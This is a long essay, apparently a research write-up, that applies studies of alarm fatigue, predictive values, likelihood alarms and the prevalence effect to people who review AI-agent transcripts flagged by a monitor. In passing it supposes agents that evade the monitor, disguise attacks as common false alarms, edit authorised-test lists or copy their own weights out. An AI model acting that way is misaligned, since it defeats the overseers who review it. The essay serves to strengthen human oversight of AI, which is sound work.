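Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how a warning's positive predictive value (PPV) affects how quickly people respond. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy in a tracking task and for reacting quickly to warnings. They reacted quickly when the PPV was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, their reactions split into a fast group and a slow group. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to optimal given the bonuses and penalties, so it was reasonable for participants to respond slowly to less reliable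 warnings.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found a less sensible pattern when they interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

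Matching does badly if a person can't tell which alarms are real. Suppose reading a transcript costs c hours, missing an attack costs L hours, the PPV is p, and the reviewer reads a random share r of the queue. The average cost per flag is:

cost = r × c + (1 − r) × p × L

The cost is linear in r, the share of transcripts the reviewer reads, so it is lowest when the reviewer reads either all of them or none. Which of the two is better depends on the break-even probability, c / L. A reviewer who matched the queue's 7.5% PPV would read 8 of the 108 transcripts and find, on average, 0.6 of the 8 attacks. The table gives the total cost in hours if each transcript takes an hour to read.

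| Strategy | Attacks found | Cost if a miss costs 100 hours | Cost if a miss costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 108 | 8 | 108 | 108 |
| Read 8 at random | 0.6 | 749 | 45 |
| Read none | 0 | 800 | 40 |

Matching is almost as bad as ignoring the queue when misses are serious, and slightly worse than ignoring it when they are minor. Reviewers can do better if they can tell from a quick look which transcripts deserve a full reading, but the result then depends on how accurate that quick look is.

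Matching is an intuitive response rather than a considered preference. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that matching persists when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit. Many people who matched rated the better strategy as superior once someone described it to them. Those who matched also scored lower on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. A written instruction to read every queued transcript would take almost no effort to write and might therefore prevent some of the damage.

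Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, found little sign that people ignore alarms because they have lost trust in them. Their 56 participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and they had no other information to check an alarm against. When the PPV was 70% or 90%, participants responded to over 90% of alarms. At lower PPVs, they responded at a rate close to the PPV they perceived. Perceived PPV predicted how often participants responded, and trust ratings did not improve the prediction. Trust was lowest at 50%, where it is hardest to predict whether an alarm is correct, and somewhat higher at 10%, seemingly because participants trusted that alarm to be wrong.

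### Hospital wards

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the heart and vital-sign monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, including silent text messages, and 381,560 of them were audible. Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no action from staff. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing.

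Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to find out whether non-actionable alarms slow nurses down. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87.1% of alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward were non-actionable. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses outside the room had responded to half and to three quarters of the potentially critical alarms.

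| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the last two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, three quarters | Ward, half | Ward, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time rose tenfold. On the ward it hardly changed, but among patients with the most alarms, a quarter of alarms went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. These results are consistent with alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may be busier. The slowest intensive care figure is also based on only 27 alarms.

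Nurses seemed more discerning in a larger study at the same hospital, which covered 38 nurses and 551 hours of film. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute if it was actionable. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports 1.2 minutes for alarms signalling a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, or about threefold over eight hours. Nurses in their first year responded faster than experienced ones. The researchers suggested that long-term fatigue may matter more than the last few hours of alarms.

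Nurses often have a reason for ignoring an alarm. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses chose not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, mostly because something about the situation reassured them. For example, a nurse may know that the child is awake and pulling at a sensor. A human reviewer who opens a flagged AI transcript from an unfamiliar project has much less context.

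The newest hospital data also suggest that staff keep responding quickly to severe alarms even when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to acknowledge severe alarms and 132 seconds to acknowledge less severe ones. The researchers estimated that 250 extra alarms an hour would delay the response to severe alarms by about 2 seconds and to less severe ones by about 52 seconds. However, they couldn't tell which alarms were true, and in interviews some staff described ignoring alarms, which one nurse compared to the boy who cried wolf.

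### Security analysts

The closest job to reviewing AI flags is probably that of an analyst in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computer networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate for his own team. Survey estimates varied. One person said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

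Most of the alarms behind the 99% figure were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule worked as intended but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a kind of folding table called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. Many flags on AI agents are probably of this kind. If an agent switches off a security check on an engineer's orders, the monitor is working correctly when it flags the action, but reviewers can still learn from such cases to dismiss its flags.

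Iyer, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the University of Illinois, collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, a period with 11 known successful attacks. That is more than 10 million alerts for each successful attack, which gives an idea of how rarely an analyst there would encounter the event that matters most. The ratio isn't a PPV, because one attack can set off many alerts and some alerts correctly report attacks that failed.

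Staff may not act on a correct alarm even after someone has escalated it. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. New detection software found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say most security centres avoid such automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrustful.

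In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts each reviewed six real cases from their own security operations centre, two of which were genuine threats. They made the right decision 60 times out of 72, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. In a case caused by software developers' ordinary work, 11 of the 12 correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that they had judged by whether the activity felt normal. Three analysts also dismissed a real connection from an infected machine to its attacker.

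The study is small, and a third of its cases were real, far more than analysts normally see. Still, it suggests a danger in learning from false alarms. Analysts who judge by what feels normal will usually be right, because nearly everything is normal, but they would also dismiss an attack that an AI agent had made to look like a common false alarm. Requiring reviewers to write down what caused a flag before dismissing it would take longer, but it would show which dismissals rest on a feeling.

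### Air traffic controllers

A high false alarm rate doesn't always lead people to ignore real alarms. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 alerts warning American controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded later. A companion paper on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found that false alerts weren't associated with more aircraft coming too close.

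Controllers were watching the radar anyway and often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so the alert mostly repeated what they knew. Their alerts were also right more than half the time, whereas 1% of alarms on the children's ward were actionable. Some air traffic alerts are less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of one kind of low-altitude warning were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. A reviewer's queue is more like the West African system than the American one that Wickens and colleagues studied, so their result may not hold for it.

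### Fewer alarms, and what they cost

Raising fewer alarms helps with overload but does much less for distrust. Johansson and colleagues cite hospital projects that cut heart alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting thresholds and preparing patients' skin so that sensors stick properly. If 1% of alarms are actionable and a hospital removes half of all alarms without losing a real one, 2% of the remaining alarms are actionable. Staff are interrupted half as often, but 98 of every 100 alarms still require no action.

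Some ways of reducing alarms risk missing more real cases than others. Giving the alarm better evidence carries the least risk. Drew and colleagues found that many false heart alarms occurred because the signal was weak in some sensor leads but not in others, so they recommend using all the leads. Similarly, an AI company can let the monitor see an agent's instructions. Better information about planned work also helps. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that his team had investigated a lot of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned. A list of authorised tests could prevent similar unnecessary investigations of AI agents, provided that the agents can't edit it.

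Delays remove many more alarms. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding would have silenced nearly all of those, but staff would have reached real emergencies half a minute later and missed any that were brief. Response time is less urgent with an offline monitor, where the equivalent of a delay would be to flag only behaviour that continues over several steps. This would miss an attack that takes a single command.

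Switching off a noisy rule can do more harm than good. The analysts with the table seller couldn't turn off their rule because it also caught real attacks on databases. Anthropic's filter similarly screened out the two incidents of deleted cluster jobs.

Finally, a company can raise the threshold for all flags. Suppose a stricter filter cuts the false flags in the reviewer's queue from 100 to 50, but also cuts the attacks in it from 8 to 7. The company will catch more attacks only if reviewers become more than 8/7 times as likely to recognise each attack they see. If they had been catching 80% of attacks, they would need to catch over 91%. If they had been catching 90%, even perfect reviewing wouldn't make up for the lost attack.

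There is some evidence that people can compensate for the extra misses from a stricter threshold. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite an experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek in which a stricter threshold made the alarm miss more, but people ignored fewer of its warnings and the total number of misses didn't change. A company could check whether this holds for its own reviewers by planting synthetic attacks before the filter and counting how many the reviewers escalate at each threshold.

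### Better informed and less careful

This creates a problem for displays that correct people's overestimates. Suppose a reviewer confuses sensitivity with PPV and thinks that 81% of the queue are attacks. If this reviewer matches probabilities, they will read 87 of the 108 transcripts and find on average 6.4 of the 8 attacks. If a well-designed display then teaches them that the right figure is 7.5%, they will read 8 transcripts and find on average 0.6 attacks, about one-eleventh as many.

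Real reviewers are unlikely to match this exactly, since they can read part of a transcript before deciding. But knowing the PPV doesn't by itself tell people what to do. Wiczorek and colleagues let students practise with an alarm and then told them its true PPV, 43%. Wrong repairs and missed faults cost the same, so the best policy in the alarm task was to ignore every alarm. On average the students answered 38 of 68. (Alarms that each state their own PPV produced better decisions in the same experiment.)

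A 7.5% chance of an attack is low, but it is high enough to justify reading the transcript. Tired or busy reviewers may not realize this if the display gives only the percentage. The display could state the policy next to the number, for example that 100 of the 108 cases are probably harmless and that reviewers should read all of them because missing an attack is far worse than spending an hour on review.

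Reviewers' incentives have to match the instruction. Participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment adapted well to their payoffs, and reviewers will too. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots complied less as false alerts increased, but they flew better because they had more attention to spare for flying. Reviewers with other duties have the same reason to neglect the queue. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some security centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Reviewers judged on the share of planted attacks they catch would have a reason to keep reading carefully even when they know almost every flag is false.

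## Showing reviewers the predictive value of each flag

A company can calculate the PPV for reviewers and show it on the screen where they read flags. It can show one figure for the whole queue, such as 7.5%, or a separate figure for each flag based on how suspicious the monitor rated the transcript. It can also show checking information, which is evidence that helps a reviewer check whether a particular flag is real, such as the instructions an agent had when it switched off a security check. In experiments with alarms, separate figures helped people choose which alarms to answer, but checking information did more than separate figures to stop people from ignoring alarms that were usually false.

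### What an average hides

Many monitors give each transcript a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which it gets a flag. A reviewer who sees only the flag doesn't know whether the transcript barely passed the threshold or scored far above it. Suppose engineers sort the 108 transcripts in the running example's queue into three bands by score, with these invented results:

| Score band | Flags | Attacks | Harmless | PPV |
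|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Middle | 28 | 2 | 26 | 7% |
| Low | 70 | 1 | 69 | 1.4% |
| Whole queue | 108 | 8 | 100 | about 7.5% |

The figure for the whole queue is an average of the figures for the three bands, weighted by the number of flags in each. It is about right for the middle band, but roughly seven times too low for the high band and five times too high for the low band.

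Bands are most useful when they change what a reviewer should do. If reading a transcript takes an hour and missing an attack is as bad as losing 50 hours, reading is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 2%, so the low band isn't worth reading. The next table compares the best policies for a reviewer who knows only the average and one who knows the bands, assuming that both recognise every attack they read.

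| Cost of a missed attack | Best policy with the average | Total cost | Best policy with bands | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Read all 108 | 108 hours | Read all 108 | 108 hours |
| 50 hours | Read all 108 | 108 hours | Read the high and middle bands | 88 hours |
| 5 hours | Read none | 40 hours | Read the high band | 25 hours |

When a miss means a loss of 100 hours, the reviewer should read everything in either case, but can still use the bands to decide where to start. A reviewer who has time for only 38 transcripts would find 7 of the 8 attacks by starting with the top band, and about 3 by choosing at random.

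To calculate these figures, engineers need to know what share of attacks and what share of harmless transcripts fall in each band. Here the high band contains 5 of the 8 attacks (62.5%) and 5 of the 100 harmless transcripts (5%). A high score therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 12.5, from 8:100 to 1:1. Engineers have to use synthetic attacks to estimate the share of attacks in each band. An agent that knew how to evade the monitor would probably end up in the low band if it was flagged at all, so a company should trust the 1.4% figure least.

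If attacks became ten times rarer, the high band's positive predictive value would fall from 50% to about 9%, and a label such as "high risk" would be misleading unless someone updated the number beside it.

### Likelihood alarms

An ordinary alarm either sounds or stays silent, whereas a likelihood alarm has several levels, each with its own PPV. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* with only four participants, who did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a screen came from a signal or from noise. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such a monitor can improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood levels can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

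Bustamante and Bliss (2005) ran a larger test with rarer events in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*. Thirty students flew two simulated half-hour flights, each with 100 engine alarms, of which 18 were real. On one flight, all the alarms looked and sounded the same. The other flight had 16 red "danger" alarms, of which 14 were real (88%), and 84 yellow "warnings", of which 4 were real (5%). The students knew these percentages beforehand. To respond to an alarm, they opened a screen showing the engines' temperature and pressure, much as a reviewer opens a transcript.

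| | One kind of alarm | Two kinds of alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms checked | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms checked | 54% | 27% |
| All alarms checked | 54% | 37% |

With only one kind of alarm, students checked real and false alarms about equally often because they couldn't tell them apart. The results with two kinds are consistent with students checking nearly all the danger alarms and about a quarter of the warnings. The improvement on real alarms was larger when the flying was harder.

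Under the scoring rules, and leaving aside any effect on the students' flying, checking an alarm earned more points than ignoring it if the alarm had more than a 1 in 7 (about 14%) chance of being real. With one kind of alarm, the chance was 18%, so students should have checked every alarm, but they checked only about half. With two kinds, the best policy was to check every danger alarm and ignore every warning. The best possible score on the engine task was 54 points with one kind of alarm and 110 with two, but a student following the best policy with two kinds would have missed 4 of the 18 engine faults.

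Bands in a review queue involve the same trade-off. They save time partly because reviewers can reasonably leave the low band unread, but in the example that band contains one of the 8 attacks.

People might also change their response criterion, meaning how much evidence they require before they respond. This is separate from how well they can tell real alarms from false ones. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, measured both in 40 students on a similar simulated flight. When only 10% of alarms were real, students scored 0.77 for accuracy with a likelihood alarm and 0.51 with a binary one. (A score of 0.5 means answering real and false alarms equally often.) Their overall readiness to respond was almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.41. When 90% of alarms were real, students answered nearly all of them with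 either system. So the levels helped students choose better without making them more or less willing to respond. But Bustamante and Bliss's students checked fewer alarms overall when there were two kinds, so a company that introduces bands should watch whether its reviewers start to read less.

In Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), 60 people watched for faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic to order supplies. One alarm system was binary, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 43%. The other, a likelihood system, split the same alerts into alarms with a PPV of 88% and warnings with a PPV of 29%. Among people who had no way to check an alert, those with the binary system answered about two thirds of its alarms, while those with the likelihood system answered 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.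 The second group made fewer wrong decisions, placed more correct orders and trusted the system more. People may not count a warning as a mistake when nothing is wrong, because a warning means only that something may be wrong.

Not every study has found a benefit. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for three alert levels over two in their flight experiments, but their levels reflected how close two aircraft might come, not how likely an alert was to be right.

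### How many levels to show

Alarm systems with more levels give more exact information, but people have to remember what each level means. In the experiment where students ignored many binary alarms with a PPV of 43%, Wiczorek and colleagues also tested systems with three and four levels. Silence counts as one level, so the three-level system had two kinds of alert and the four-level system had three.

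| System | Kind of alert | PPV | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Alarm | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Warning | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Alarm | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Upper warning | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Lower warning | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four levels. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, with no clear reduction in missed faults. If students responded to real and false alerts of the same kind equally often, they left about 13 of the 29 detected faults unrepaired with the binary alarm, 12 with three levels and 9 with four. With only 44 students, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

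A fifth level seems to add little. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Balaud and Manzey recommend four.

Students using a four-level alarm system responded to most of the upper two kinds of alert and almost none of the lowest, as if the system were a binary alarm with a higher threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* tested whether a stricter binary alarm of this kind would work just as well. Only the four-level system and the stricter binary alarm helped people tell real faults from false ones better than the usual binary alarm did. People missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, even though it failed to sound for more of them.

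This is a good argument for a high threshold in a setting like that plant, where 30% of containers were faulty and nobody could check an alarm, but it is weaker for rare attacks that a reviewer can investigate. In the running example, an equally simple system would send reviewers only the high band, so 3 of the 8 attacks would never reach a person. Bands let reviewers start with the flags most likely to be attacks without discarding the rest.

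### Giving reviewers something to check

A PPV describes a group of flags, so a reviewer can't use even an accurate one to determine which flags in the group are real. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people behave when they can check whether an alarm is real. They ran four experiments with 256 students in total, using a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system inspected a container about every ten seconds. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, to produce PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and assigned each student to one of them.

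Before the main task, students practised on 100 containers and heard a buzzer after each mistake. Manzey and colleagues then showed them how many hits, misses and false alarms the system had produced. The experiments therefore show fairly directly how people use an accurate PPV for a whole monitor. The lowest PPV, 10%, is close to that of the queue in the running example.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | What students did when 10% of alarms were real |
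|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked almost all of them |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked most of them |
| 4 | 60 | Check possible | Two | Ignored most of them |

In the first experiment, which may share its data with the very similar 2010 study of trust in alarms, students' behaviour varied widely when the PPV was 50% or less. Of the 35 students in those conditions, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered only some, and 3 answered nearly all. Missing a real alarm and answering a false one were penalised equally, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy when fewer than half were real. It also gave students more time for their other task, ordering supplies.

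In the second experiment, students could open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Of the 32 students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% or 30%, only 2 ignored more than half of the alarms in the second half of the experiment, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% for those whose alarms had a PPV of 70%. The students with less reliable alarms did better because they checked nearly every alarm, while the others often acted without checking.

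The extra care slowed students down. Across the three lowest PPVs, they placed about 61 correct orders in each half of the experiment, compared with 75 when they had no way to check. By a rough calculation from the scoring rules, many of the checks weren't worthwhile. A check took eight seconds, long enough to complete about three quarters of an order, worth about 1.2 points. At a PPV of 10%, a check gained about 0.4 points on average by preventing mistakes. Manzey and colleagues suggest that students disliked missing a fault more than raising a false alarm, even though the penalty was the same. This bias would be useful in a review team, because a missed attack probably does more harm than a false alarm.

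In the third experiment, students had to inspect two measurements, which nearly doubled the time each check took but reduced checking only slightly. Only 3 of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, 3 of the 12 students with a PPV of 10% ignored more than 90% of alarms, though checking was still the most common response at 30% and 50%. This suggests that a company should worry more about what else its reviewers have to do at the same time than about how long a transcript takes to read.

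These results probably overstate how much checking information would help with AI transcripts. The students could settle the question in seconds by looking at an image, while a reviewer may read for an hour and still be unsure. The students also knew that at least 5% of containers were faulty, and at that rate even those with the worst alarm found a real fault about once in ten alarms. A reviewer working through the low band would find an attack about once in 70 flags, and the results don't show whether people would keep checking at that rate.

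Reviewers' beliefs about the consequences of an error can also affect how much they check. *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2016) describes an experiment in which 72 students looked for the number 3 in blurry pictures with help from an automatic system. Some read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid. The scoring was the same for both groups. When the system was prone to false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer spent points on a second look much more often. A display could remind reviewers what a missed attack might lead to, since PPV doesn't measure those consequences.

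### Evidence that the score already includes

Reviewers gain most from checking information that the monitor has not already used. Suppose a transcript is in the high band because the agent switched off a security check. The band's 50% probability of an attack already reflects that. If a reviewer sees the same command highlighted and treats it as new evidence, ten times as likely in an attack as in harmless work, they count it twice and wrongly raise their estimate to 91%.

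If the monitor couldn't see the instruction that led to the command, that instruction may be new evidence. A request from an engineer to switch the check off would make an attack much less likely. The display should still highlight the suspicious command so the reviewer doesn't have to search hours of work for it, but it could include a note that the score already takes the command into account.

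### Combining bands with checking

Wiczorek and Manzey also gave half of their 60 participants a way to check alerts. In this half, people with the binary system checked 92% of alarms. People with the likelihood system checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and acted on the rest directly. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions, because a check always gave the right answer. The likelihood system's remaining advantage was that people got more of their other work done.

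Even that advantage may not always hold. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey's *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (2015) found that likelihood alarms were no better than binary ones when checking cost more. Changing the proportion of alarms to warnings did not affect performance.

Reviewers of AI transcripts have less to gain from acting on a flag without checking it. Participants saved time by doing this when an alarm was 88% likely to be correct, and a mistake led only to an unnecessary repair. If half of the flags in the high band are harmless, a reviewer should usually read the transcript before anyone undoes the agent's work or starts an investigation. Bands would still help the reviewer decide how much time to give a case before dismissing it.

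### Whether to print the number

The main argument for printing the PPV is that people so often miscalculate it. About three in four fail to work it out even from natural frequencies, and a printed figure requires no calculation. The figure is also guaranteed to be correct, but only if the base rate and the monitor's error rates are correct.

The students in Manzey and colleagues' study estimated their alarm's accuracy quite well after 100 practice cases with immediate feedback, but attacks are too rare for reviewers to learn each band's PPV this way. A reviewer who read 100 flags from the low band would have about a one in four chance of seeing no attack, and could then easily conclude that the band was worthless.

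However, showing a low predictive value can lead reviewers to dismiss a flag, especially if they respond to flags only about as often as the flags are correct. When people can't check an alarm and misses are dangerous, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving them clear, binding orders instead of leaving the decision to them. Their example is collision-avoidance systems in airliners, where pilots normally have to respond to every alarm. A company could likewise require reviewers to read every flagged transcript and let them decide only what to do afterwards.

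Reviewers may also anchor on the number, staying too close to it when they see further evidence. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) found a related bias. It fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to choose one of two answers, and found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. The study concerned the system's verdict, not a printed PPV, but a reviewer could treat "1.4%" as a verdict that the transcript is harmless.

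Reviewers are right to start from the PPV, since Bayes' rule requires it. A transcript in the low band has odds of 1 to 69 of being an attack. If the reviewer finds something 100 times as likely in an attack as in harmless work, the chance of an attack rises to about 59%. But a reviewer who has just read "1.4%" may skim the transcript and miss that evidence.

Hiding the figure at first could reduce that danger. The software could sort the queue by band, have the reviewer read a transcript and write down what caused the flag, and only then show the PPV. The reviewer would read without an anchor but still have the right figure before deciding whether to escalate. Reviewers might guess the band from a transcript's place in the queue, so the software would have to mix in some cases from other bands.

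Showing one predictive value for the whole queue seems the least useful option, because it can discourage reviewers without helping them find the attacks. Showing a value for each band is better if reviewers also get information for checking the flags and an instruction about what to read. The company could test this by planting synthetic attacks in every band and comparing how many of them reviewers catch when they see the values from the start, only after reading, or not at all. The low band needs the most planted attacks, because a value shown there is most likely to make a reviewer stop reading.

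## The prevalence effect: missing the rare real case

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Because of it, a reviewer who trusts the monitor and reads every transcript in the queue can still dismiss a real attack. Base-rate neglect leads reviewers to think too many flags are real. The prevalence effect works in the opposite direction, by making them need more convincing before they call any particular case real. One reviewer could easily show both, guessing that 80% of flags mark attacks and then, after weeks of harmless transcripts, reading a real attack and seeing nothing wrong with it.

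Fading attention over a long shift, known as the vigilance decrement, is a separate problem. To prevent it, the European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. In the classic vigilance experiments, signals appeared only briefly, so a moment's distraction could make someone miss one. But a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and so does a transcript. People still miss more targets when they are rare. Attention may be part of the reason even early in a shift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of the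 rare ones to mind wandering.

### Luggage and mammograms

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to the prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found the effect in newly trained airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but without a matching figure for common threats, we can't tell how much of that is due to rarity.

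The best evidence from people at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms, 27% compared with 20%, though this could be due to chance. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six readers, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one.

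Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists also knew the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. If reviewers of AI transcripts missed 30% of the 8 attacks in the running example's queue, they would lose two or three, at least as many as the monitor and filter lose together.

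Misses may be even more common for the rarest kinds of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Those figures come from *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), which found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players saw plenty of illegal items overall, so both the total frequency and the frequency of each kind seem to matter. A reviewer who often sees agents switch off security checks might therefore still miss an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server.

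### When caution is correct

Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons for missing a real case. One is that the person can't tell real cases from harmless ones very well. The theory measures this ability with d′, which researchers also call sensitivity, though it isn't the share of real cases caught. The other is a strict response criterion, meaning the person needs a lot of evidence to call a case real. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms, while a lower d′ makes at least one kind of error more common without reducing the other.

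Rarity mostly changes the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, while the change in d′ was small enough to be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

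The radiologists may be an exception. Their error rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the experiment, so they seem to have been both more cautious and worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic.

A stricter criterion is often right when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer judging an equal mix of attacks and harmless transcripts would miss 10% of the attacks and wrongly escalate 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table shows how many errors this reviewer would make under different criteria on 1,000 transcripts that include 10 attacks. It assumes, as is standard in the theory, that the evidence for attacks and for harmless transcripts follows two normal curves of equal width.

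| Criterion | Attacks missed, of 10 | Harmless transcripts escalated, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the equal mix | 1 | 99 |
| Equal numbers of both errors | 5 | 5 |
| Fewest errors in total | 7 | 1 |

A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible should miss 7 of the 10 attacks. The best criterion depends on the costs of the two errors. The reviewer should call a case real when the evidence is more likely under an attack than under harmless work by a factor of at least:

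(harmless cases / attacks) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

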